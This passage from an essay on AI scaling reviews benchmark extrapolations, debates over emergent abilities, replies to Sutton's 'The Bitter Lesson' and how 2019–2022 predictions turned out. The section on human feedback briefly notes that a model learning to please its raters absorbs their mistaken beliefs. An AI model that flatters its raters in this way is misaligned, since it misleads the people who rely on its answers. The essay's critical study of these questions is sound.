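A model can thus go from useless to reliable on a long task without learning anything that nostalgebraist would count as a new skill. He thought this might explain the jump in arithmetic, but objected that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps and improves smoothly. One odd word does not ruin a paragraph. He added that the argument only applies when the chance of success at each step is passing through the right range. Both points are fair, but computer programs and proofs are more like arithmetic than prose, because a single mistake can make them worthless. Much of the work that people hope or fear AI will do is of this kind.

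His most personal reason was that he had read tens of thousands of samples of machine text. He wrote that larger models went on for longer before they failed, but failed just as badly. In one sample, GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film had Dumbledore die and then turn up alive in hospital, before the text became an amateur film review. A person who gets half the questions right in a mathematics test probably understands about half the material, but a model might get half right because it fails at random, is sensitive to the wording, or is imitating a student who makes mistakes. This is a good warning against reading a model's score as one would a person's. It is a weaker argument about what future models will be able to do, because a model that fails seldom enough can do useful work however strange its failures are.

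He predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-3 was not. He also thought that people reason partly by producing a stream of talk and then criticising it, and that a language model would do better inside a larger system that supplied the criticism. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to check their own reasoning, but that does not show he was wrong about what scaling prediction alone would achieve.

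### Finnveden's extrapolation

A contributor to the alignment forums, Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the disputed step with numbers. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on dozens of benchmarks. He sorted these into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and common sense, and put all the scores on one scale:

adjusted score = (accuracy − score from guessing) / (best possible score − score from guessing)

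On a test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If the best possible score is 95%, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.5.

Finnveden plotted the adjusted scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Scores in most categories rose at similar rates, so he extended the trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves, which flatten near the maximum score. He then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much computation each level of loss would need, and multiplied that by the price of computation. This method assumes that two models with the same loss will do equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little. He called this assumption crucial and was happy to make it.

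He concluded that nearly perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's computation, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought it more likely than not that developers would reach them with 100,000 to a million times the computation, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better software and cheaper hardware might cut that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Even then, the web might not contain enough text for training, and he considered books, emails and video as further sources.

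His conclusions about ability were much more modest than the graph alone would suggest. He expected such a model to automate many short tasks in customer service, scheduling and research assistance. He thought it probably couldn't automate most of the economy, because the benchmarks don't test long-term planning or coming up with new scientific ideas. But he wanted people to invest heavily in preparing in case it could.

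The benchmarks limit even these conclusions. Models sometimes exploit patterns that a test's designers missed, as BERT did with the word "not". Finnveden knew about this problem, but thought it less serious when one model does well on many tasks with at most 100 examples of each. The human score can also be easy to match, because people who label ambiguous questions often disagree. A model that gives a plausible answer every time may match them without being reliable enough for a business to depend on.

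Finnveden checked the forecast in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he found that PaLM's average was exactly on the curve he had fitted to GPT-3. Some categories were above the curve, while question answering and pronoun puzzles were below it. He did not consider the match strong evidence, because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily and because two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend. In 2023 he added GPT-4, which had comparable scores on only four of the benchmarks. Its average was on the curve, with school science questions above it and two other benchmarks below.

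These results are respectable for a method that many people would have called naive. They suggest that loss predicted average scores on familiar tests fairly well, which is part of the disputed step. They are much weaker evidence about general ability, because language models could already attempt all the tasks in 2020.

Chinchilla made powerful AI look nearer under some forecasting methods and further away under others. A forecast that extends benchmark scores should move earlier, because developers can reach a given loss with less computation. But one part of Cotra's biological anchors forecast starts from the number of connections in a brain and estimates the computation needed to train a network with that many parameters. Under Chinchilla's formula, such a network needs far more data, and therefore more computation. Finnveden recalculated that part and found that the median computation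 rose by a factor of about 300.

### The same curves in academic papers

Researchers writing for academic readers mostly used scaling laws to plan training. Hoffmann and colleagues worked for a company, but their paper is typical. A team usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can train a very large model only once, so it needs to choose the right size before it starts. The risks they discuss are toxic language, bias and private information, which they thought would need more care as datasets grew. They found that Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but that its unprompted text was about as toxic, so better prediction did not necessarily make a model more toxic.

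Others saw the curves as a problem of cost. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had complained that the price of large models kept many researchers out, and the scaling laws strengthen that complaint because each further gain requires multiplying the amount of computation.

Some academics did forecast from such trends. Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, measured how computation had grown with accuracy in image recognition, translation and other fields. They extended the trends and concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Jared Moore's 2022 estimate of what perfect scores on a set of English tasks would cost was a forecast of the same kind. (Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley also collected forecasts of benchmark scores, but those came from the judgement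 of human forecasters.)

Moore and Finnveden both extended curves of benchmark scores and arrived at costs of $1 billion or more. Moore took $1 billion as a reason to think that nobody would spend that much. Finnveden compared the same sum with DeepMind's yearly spending and Google's $130 billion in cash, and took it as a reason to prepare. They disagreed about how much somebody would be willing to pay, which has little to do with whether language models can understand or reason. Finnveden was closer to the truth about spending, since companies went on to spend far more than either estimate on AI.

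### Are the jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected cases of sudden improvement from work on GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and other models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted scores against training computation and found that, on tasks such as three-digit addition, models did about as well as chance over a wide range of sizes and then much better. Wei's co-authors included Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researchers behind the name "foundation model", so interest in sudden abilities extended beyond people who worried about catastrophe.

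One of their cases was a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it, which looked like evidence that scaling could not teach this skill, and some people blamed the design of the network. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance. However, nostalgebraist had complained that OpenAI used very poor prompts for this test, so some of the improvement may come from differences in prompting.

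Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If only perfect answers earn a point, the average score is p⁵, whereas the average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p).

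| Chance that each token is right | Perfect answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The middle column rises sharply while the last falls steadily, although they describe the same model.

They tested this explanation in three ways. First, they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and the jump became a smooth improvement. Next, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-bench tasks involved just two strict scoring methods. Finally, they used a strict measure to produce apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

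The calculation is the same as janus's, but the emphasis differs. A forecaster who can measure p in small models can predict the jump, but it is still real for someone who needs a correct answer. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is no better than one with five. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore weakened the claim that abilities appear for no visible reason, but they did not show that users or governments will have time to adjust. Steinhardt's worry about slow institutions still applies if nobody has measured p on the task that turns out to matter.

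Not every jump in ability comes from how tasks are scored. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same data and compared them at equal loss. Models with equal loss scored about the same whatever their size, as Finnveden had assumed. On some tasks, though, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring methods. If that is right, performance can depend on loss rather than size and still show no sign of improvement before the threshold.

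### Forecasting task scores, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had some success predicting its performance. It predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computation, and GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most 1/1,000. Results on a chosen set of problems are harder to predict than loss, and this was evidence that researchers can sometimes predict them.

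Scaling laws often fail to predict performance on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, reviewed the published evidence and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different set of text, could completely change the trend. Finnveden's average may have done well partly because errors on individual tasks cancelled out. Errors can't cancel out in this way when someone is trying to predict when a model will acquire one particular dangerous skill.

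Developers also no longer rely on pre-training alone, so the original formulas describe a smaller part of what they do. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. After experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

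R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that it approaches. C is the computation spent on this training, C_mid is the amount that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and B determines how steep the curve is. The researchers could use the early part of a run to predict the results of a much longer one, up to 100,000 hours. Some training methods raised the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it.

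Unlike the line that encouraged people in 2020, this curve has a ceiling, A. Once a model is near A, more computation helps less and less, and progress depends on finding a better method. The curve also forecasts success on problems like those in the training set. It shares a limitation with the older formulas, because a high success rate on mathematics problems does not show how well the model will do at other work.

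A developer can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked problems. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, which often made it check its work. Such interventions raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 50% to 57% without further training.

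In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one task, simple counting questions were surrounded by irrelevant details, and some models paid more attention to those details the longer they reasoned. A forecaster who had extended the curve from competition mathematics to these questions would have wrongly predicted that accuracy would rise with longer reasoning.

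## How academics and alignment researchers read "The Bitter Lesson"

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton used the history of AI to argue for relying on computation. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who later shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work, published the essay ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. His argument was broader than the scaling laws, which summarise a few years of experiments with one family of models. People who believed in large language models came to cite the essay to support their view, although it never mentions such models and Sutton has since criticised them.

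### Seventy years of examples

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason was the falling price of computation. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years, for example, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold in 20 years. A researcher who needs results in three years benefits from building in what people already know about the task. Over a longer period, a method that can use the extra computation overtakes one that relies on this built-in knowledge.

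| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search on special hardware, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, in a program that learned to judge positions by playing itself |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
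| Computer vision | Edges, cylinder-like shapes and hand-designed features | Deep neural networks |

Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then levels off until a rival approach succeeds with more computation. He named search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. Because the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", he wanted researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

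OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier, but Sutton did not discuss language models beyond remarking that statistics and computation had gradually taken over natural language processing. He did not claim that predicting text would lead to general intelligence or that every method improves with scale, and he gave no dates. He chose his four fields as prominent examples of the pattern, so they can't show how often methods with built-in knowledge have continued to work better.

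Some academics have looked for the pattern more systematically. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles in 20 years of papers from CVPR, a large computer vision conference. It also cites a study of one common type of reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilising training did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) thought GPT-type models had shown the lesson to be much truer than Sutton could have imagined, but also asked where its limits are.

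### Brooks on the human work that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week. He started with convolution, a design that most image-recognition networks used at the time. A small filter of weights w passes over the image and calculates

output(i, j) = sum over a and b of w(a, b) × image(i + a, j + b)

The weights are the same at every position (i, j), so a filter that detects an ear in one corner of a picture will detect it anywhere. People know that an object stays the same object when it moves, and they built this knowledge into the network, which leaves it much less to learn. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a three-by-three filter has nine weights, while a layer that connects every pixel to every output has 100 million.

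Sutton himself praised modern vision networks for using only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". But convolution builds in assumptions about space and symmetry, and a few paragraphs later he listed both among the things researchers should not build in. His advice is easier to defend if it means that researchers should build in as little as possible and keep it general.

Brooks also argued that researchers had moved the human work into preparing data and designing networks. His example was a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a stage that recognises colours under different lighting, or they could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks thought the second option built in knowledge just as much as the first,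 and called the claim that it avoided human knowledge "sleight of hand". He made the same argument about the work of designing a network and its training for each problem.

His other objections were about the resources that large networks need. A network may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and training on that scale was already too expensive for many universities. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. He also reported that Moore's law was slowing down, and that some computer architects expected the power of a single chip to take 20 years to double instead of one. This last objection addresses Sutton's argument most directly, because he relied on computation getting cheaper. Companies still scaled up language models, since they could also buy more chips. But growth that comes from larger budgets must end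 eventually, and Sutton's 70 years of history don't show what happens then.

### Welling on the amount of data

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought Sutton had left out data. As Jack Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, reported, Welling called the trade-off between bias and variance the "most fundamental lesson" of machine learning:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

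Bias is the error from wrong assumptions, and variance is the error from learning from one limited sample rather than another. No method can predict the noise. Suppose a built-in rule for a car's braking distance is always wrong by one metre. Leaving noise aside, its squared error is 1, however much data there is. A learner with no rule averages n measurements, each with a variance of 100, so its squared error is 100/n. The rule is much better at ten measurements, where the learner's error is 10, equally good at 100, and much worse at 10,000, where the learner's error is 0.01.

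A system's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it starts with that favour some solutions over others. Welling argued that researchers need less of it as data becomes plentiful. He thought self-driving cars would not have enough data for every situation, so engineers would have to supply some knowledge of physics. He expected general intelligence to require model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions.

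His account explains Sutton's examples and also predicts exceptions. Computers can play a practically unlimited number of Go games, so hand-written Go knowledge was bound to become a handicap. But a built-in assumption that is exactly right adds no bias, so it does no harm however much data there is. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on such a case, lattice field theory, in which physicists simulate fields on a grid of points. Cranmer said that some of these problems are close to hopeless with ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and gave protein folding and computer graphics as further examples. He thought the bitter lesson applied more to subjects that people understand poorly.

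Language seems closer to the second kind of field, since nobody has a theory of English as exact as the symmetries of physics. One reader of Brooks's post pointed out that it is not obvious how to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

### A forecast and an explanation of resistance

Gwern Branwen, who cited the essay in his own essay on GPT-3, used its lesson to contrast DeepMind with OpenAI. In his account, DeepMind expected to build general intelligence by reproducing the human brain module by module, inventing and tuning each one, while OpenAI was betting that large, simple networks trained with simple learning methods would acquire the same abilities on their own. One of his readers worried that much of the existing safety research would only help with "a hypothetical kind of AI", while companies were building a different kind.

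Sutton's history favours OpenAI's side of that contrast. But it is incomplete as a forecast, because many methods are general and use a lot of computation, and Sutton does not say which will work. The case for language models in particular had to come from GPT-3 and the scaling laws.

Branwen also used the lesson to explain why experts resisted scaling. In his account, they could admit that their own elaborate work was a dead end, "swallow the bitter lesson" and budget tens of millions for computation, or they could tweet that GPT-3 had shown that scaling was finished. He expected most to tweet. Sutton had similarly said that the chess researchers "were not good losers" and had complained that brute force was not how people played.

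This may be true of some people, but it doesn't answer the objections Brooks and Welling raised about cost and data, which are good or bad regardless of what the two had invested. In April 2019 Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, offered a kinder explanation. He thought that betting on computation and betting on data lead researchers to different questions and different skills, and he worried that those who ran very large experiments would end up "speaking a different language" from everyone else. This explanation applies equally to both sides. It also fits Brooks's complaint about expense, since researchers can't learn from running experiments they can't afford.

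Opinion did not divide neatly between academics and alignment researchers. Sutton had spent much of his career in universities. According to Brooks, many newcomers to AI shared Sutton's outlook, but designing specialised structure was much more popular at a National Academy of Sciences workshop on deep learning that same month. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 17% accepted a strong version of the lesson, compared with the 47% that respondents had predicted. Stuart Russell, who fears a catastrophe, expected a return to designs based partly on logic, the kind Sutton thought would lose.

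### Systems nobody designed to be understood

The essay's advice on research is its most disturbing part for anyone worried about control. Sutton wanted the search for approximations to a complex world to be done "by our methods, not by us". Programmers who write a chess program's rules by hand know what they told it, even when the program is wrong. If Sutton is right, the most capable systems will contain very little that anyone put there deliberately. Sutton was recommending this approach, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make much the same observation when they complain that companies grow AI systems without understanding them.

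The lesson also makes one possible remedy, building systems from parts that people can read, look unpromising. On Sutton's account, such systems will eventually fall behind learned ones, and companies that compete on performance will abandon them. Safety techniques would then have to work on learned systems, as Paul Christiano had argued on other grounds in 2016.

People may still be able to understand learned systems. Researchers found a model of the board inside Othello-GPT and traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, although no one had designed either mechanism. This work is slow and covers only small parts of a network, but it shows that a complicated learned system can contain pieces simple enough to describe.

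### What people build into a language model

Whether language models confirm the lesson depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. They have no built-in grammar, dictionary or theory of the physical world. Their design, the transformer, gives each token a summary of the tokens before it:

summary of token i = sum over earlier tokens j, and i itself, of weight(i, j) × content(j)

The network learns how to calculate the weights and the contents. People decided that tokens come in an order and that any token may matter to any later one, but they built in nothing about nouns, verbs or objects, and the design is not even specific to language. Gwern's *Bibliography (241)* lists an OpenAI result in which "the same exact model", trained on sequences of pixels instead of words, could complete pictures. The transformer is human design, as Brooks would insist, but it contains very little knowledge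 about language. Dividing text into tokens is more of a human decision, and if Branwen was right to blame it for GPT-3's trouble with long numbers, it is a small example of a built-in choice that became a handicap.

Linguistic structure therefore proved unnecessary for the text tasks that models now do well, such as DeBERTa's pronoun test. But those models learned from an enormous amount of text, and structure may well be necessary for learning a language from as little as a child hears, or for learning one with little written text. It is harder to tell whether the models of time, space and causality that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked for are necessary, because nobody has yet built a system with general capability, with or without them.

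The training text is a more serious difficulty for the claim that language models learn without human knowledge, because people wrote it and developers chose which parts to keep. At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, the vision researcher Alexei Efros compared AI to stone soup, the folk tale in which travellers offer to make soup from stones and water and persuade the villagers to add vegetables. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, he called data the "unsung hero" of the AI revolution.

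Yet Sutton's essay counted speech recognition as a success for the lesson, and credited it partly to "learning on huge training sets", which were recordings of people. So in 2019 he was objecting to researchers writing their theories of a task into a program, which training on recordings doesn't do. By that standard, web text isn't built-in structure either. Human feedback is a less clear case. Raters mostly tell a model what to aim for and leave it to find out how, much as the rules of chess define winning. But a model that learns to please its raters will also pick up their beliefs, including mistaken ones.

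### Sutton's doubts about language models

By September 2025 Sutton was applying a stricter standard. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and there is only so much text on the internet. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and said this would be one more instance of the lesson. ("Dead end", the phrase in the interview's headline, was Patel's wording.)

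Sutton thinks intelligence consists in achieving goals, and he denied that predicting the next token counts as a goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." An agent that acts and sees the result can find out that it was wrong. He argued that a language model in conversation gets no such correction, and that its parameters would not change even if it did.

Patel suggested that a developer could start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that people could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too, but that in practice doing so had always turned out badly because people get locked into that approach. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology. Branwen had explained resistance to scaling in the same way, but Sutton applied the explanation to the people who scaled language models.

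He did not dismiss everything they had done. He was surprised by how well neural networks handle language, and said that search and learning, which researchers once called "weak methods" because neither uses special knowledge, "have just totally won". He also made a much more modest claim for the lesson than many people do, calling it an observation about one period of 70 years that need not hold for the next 70.

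### Patel and Karpathy in reply

Patel returned to the subject in October, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, using two programs that both sides like to cite. AlphaGo began with records of human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and became the better player. This supports Sutton, but AlphaGo was already better than any human despite starting from human data. Patel also borrowed a comparison between training text and fossil fuel, which is limited but which an economy may need before it can move to something better.

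Patel's strongest argument was that a model can learn from reward only if it sometimes earns some. If a problem has a single correct answer of 100 tokens, and a network picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of earning any reward is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰, so it would never learn anything. After training on human text, the network gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever produced them. He noted that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

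Patel was less convincing when he described text prediction as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token. The formulas can be made to look alike, but, as Sutton objected, the model's guess doesn't affect what comes next. Patel also conceded that language models lack continual learning and rely on data that will run out, and he expected that if they do reach AGI first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's plan.

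In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, wrote that "The Bitter Lesson" had become a "biblical text" at AI laboratories. Researchers decided whether an idea was worth pursuing by asking whether it was "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it would improve with added computation. Karpathy was amused that Sutton didn't think the laboratories' own models qualified. He thought Sutton had a point, because people write the text the models are trained on, curate the examples for fine-tuning and adjust the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning.

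But he doubted that anyone had a purer method that would work outside a game as simple and closed as Go. Animals do not learn from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. He called training on text "our crappy evolution", a practical way to set billions of parameters before learning from experience begins. He concluded that language models were bitter lesson pilled "practically", at least compared with what came before. A harsher reply on LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, called Sutton's description of the models "deeply confused" and complained of people who insist that a model can never do things it already does.

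AlphaZero settled the question for Go because DeepMind could compare the same kind of system with and without human games, but nobody can yet make that comparison for general capability. Sutton is trying to build one of the two systems it would require. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to develop agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...* reported in 2026 that, on the same podcast, he called replacing scarce human text with model-generated text "a big mistake".

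He has also argued that ordinary generative AI can't do real science because it can't evaluate and develop its own results, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. This argument applies to models that only continue text and so can't check whether a new idea is right, but not to those that can run a program or submit a proof to a checker. Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is different because a system can be given the goal of finding a proof. In the physical world, he thought, a machine has to learn from the world itself what its actions will do.

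## Predictions from 2019 to 2022 and how they came out

Rich Sutton gave no dates in "The Bitter Lesson", so no result could have proved him wrong by now. Several others who argued about scaling between 2019 and 2022 made more specific predictions, and much of what they predicted can now be checked. Professional forecasters badly underestimated how fast language models would improve at mathematics. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published examples of language model failures that a later model mostly handled, though they were right that such models would keep making mistakes. Gwern Branwen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both took scaling seriously, predicted the technology more accurately than how people would use it.

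### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be scored if it has a date and a specific result, and if people who disagree about everything else can agree on whether it came true. An example is "A model will score 50% on this mathematics test by June 2025." "Language models will never really understand" cannot be scored, because it has no date and people disagree about what would count as understanding. Nostalgebraist's expectation that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal" has the same problem. Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" was specific enough to be proved wrong. Most of the dates in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast are still in the future.

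Forecasters who give probabilities need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. A common one for a yes-or-no question is

score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Most predictions about scaling came without probabilities, as sentences in essays and blog posts, so whoever scores them has to decide how close is close enough.

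### Marcus, Davis and the grape juice

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis wanted to test GPT-3, but OpenAI kept putting them off, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access, ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review, described the results, and one example became famous. In the prompt, you have poured yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly added about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty. The prompt ended with "So you", and GPT-3 continued with "drink it. You are now dead."

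Marcus and Davis pointed out that shops sell cranberry and grape juice already mixed. They thought GPT-3 wrote the ending because such words often follow phrases like "you can't smell anything". They concluded that it learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". They wrote that more data would make its language more fluent but would not make it trustworthy.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) includes all 157 tests, so readers can check this interpretation. Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings: "temperature 0", at which GPT-3 always produced the most probable continuation, and one that added some randomness. The grape-juice story went badly in all four runs, including two in which the prompt was missing the word "juice" after "cranberry". The drinker died in two runs and fell ill in another, and in the fourth a brother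 gave the drinker a worrying look.

Marcus and Davis had also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature 0, GPT-3 predicted harm whatever was added to the drink. In these three versions the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers as successes. This supports their view that GPT-3 was following the shape of the story, but it also means that the bleach answer was no better evidence that GPT-3 knew bleach was harmful than the grape-juice answer was that it didn't know grape juice was safe. Stories in which somebody absentmindedly adds something to a drink and cannot smell it do usually end badly.

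GPT-3 answered correctly when told that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and given "safe" and "dangerous" as options. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the information. Better wording could hardly have made it pass more reliably if the information weren't there. However, a single correct choice between two options could also be luck.

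They counted 71 of the 157 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those that got sensible answers. They kept no record of the discarded prompts, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions of this kind.

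### The same prompts two years later

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried the prompts again in June 2022 on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet* (2022), he reported that the drinker took a sip to see whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice. He tested six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and gave the new version 4.5 points.

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer version in 2022 |
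|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| A table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table |
| A lawyer whose suit is stained but whose bathing suit is clean | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, but notes that this would not normally be appropriate |
| Penny's reason not to buy Jack a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" |
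| Where are the clothes left at the dry cleaner's? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |
| Stirring lemonade with a cigarette | Turns into a text about a cremation company | The ash makes the lemonade bitter |

He also tried nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2 in January 2020, and thought the new version got between five and seven right. He saw a pattern in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something simple, and a larger model does it a year or two later. He added that Marcus might still be right about some deeper deficiency, but none of the published examples had turned out to depend on it.

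Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), accepted that the newer version was more likely to answer any given question correctly. But Davis had noticed that Alexander retested only the questions the old version got wrong, so he could see improvements but no deterioration. Davis reran the whole set and found a modest difference overall. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some earlier ones, but it did worse on some questions.

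The objection is stronger than it may seem. If a model gets each question right half the time, at random, then repeating only the failures will "fix" about half of them without any change to the model. With six questions, that would be three, not much less than Alexander's 4.5. In the 2020 tests, the original GPT-3 both passed and failed two of the prompts, depending on the setting. At the setting with some randomness, it said that the table must be taken apart, and at temperature 0 it ended the cigarette story with a cigarette butt stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis marked both answers as successes, but the magazine article printed the failures. These were two of the four prompts that the newer model clearly passed.

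Alexander also attributed the improvement to size, though it may have had another cause. He described the newer model as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. The retest shows that the failures were not permanent, but it is poor evidence that scaling alone removed them.

### "Hitting a wall" and the bets

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were regularities that might not last, and that lower loss was not the same as comprehension or truthfulness. The title is hard to judge as a forecast because it gives no date or measure. It suggests that scores would stop rising, a prediction that failed within weeks, when Google described PaLM. The essay's arguments fit much better with the prediction that bigger models would still make things up, which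 was correct for years.

Marcus tried to be more precise in his reply to Alexander. He offered to bet that, if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would need only a day to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. GPT-4 did make such mistakes after its release, so he would very probably have won. But he would also have won against a much better system. If two people try 500 prompts in a day, the expected number of failures is

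failures = 500 × error rate

With 500 questions, they would get 150 examples from a model that is wrong 30% of the time, and still get five from one that is wrong 1% of the time. They can also concentrate on the kinds of question the model most often gets wrong. The bet therefore tests whether a model is almost perfect, which few people expected of GPT-4. Marcus's passing remark that it might take three paragraphs to break the next model, rather than one, is more informative. He expected failures to become harder to find, and so did Alexander.

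In 2022, with Davis's help, Marcus offered Elon Musk a better-designed bet of $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. He proposed five tests, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. These were definite tasks with a deadline, and no single clever demonstration could settle the bet. Musk did not accept, and the deadline is still three years away.

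### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley came closest to a fair test when it paid for a forecasting contest in August 2021. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check both how far the result was from their central estimate and whether they had considered it plausible.

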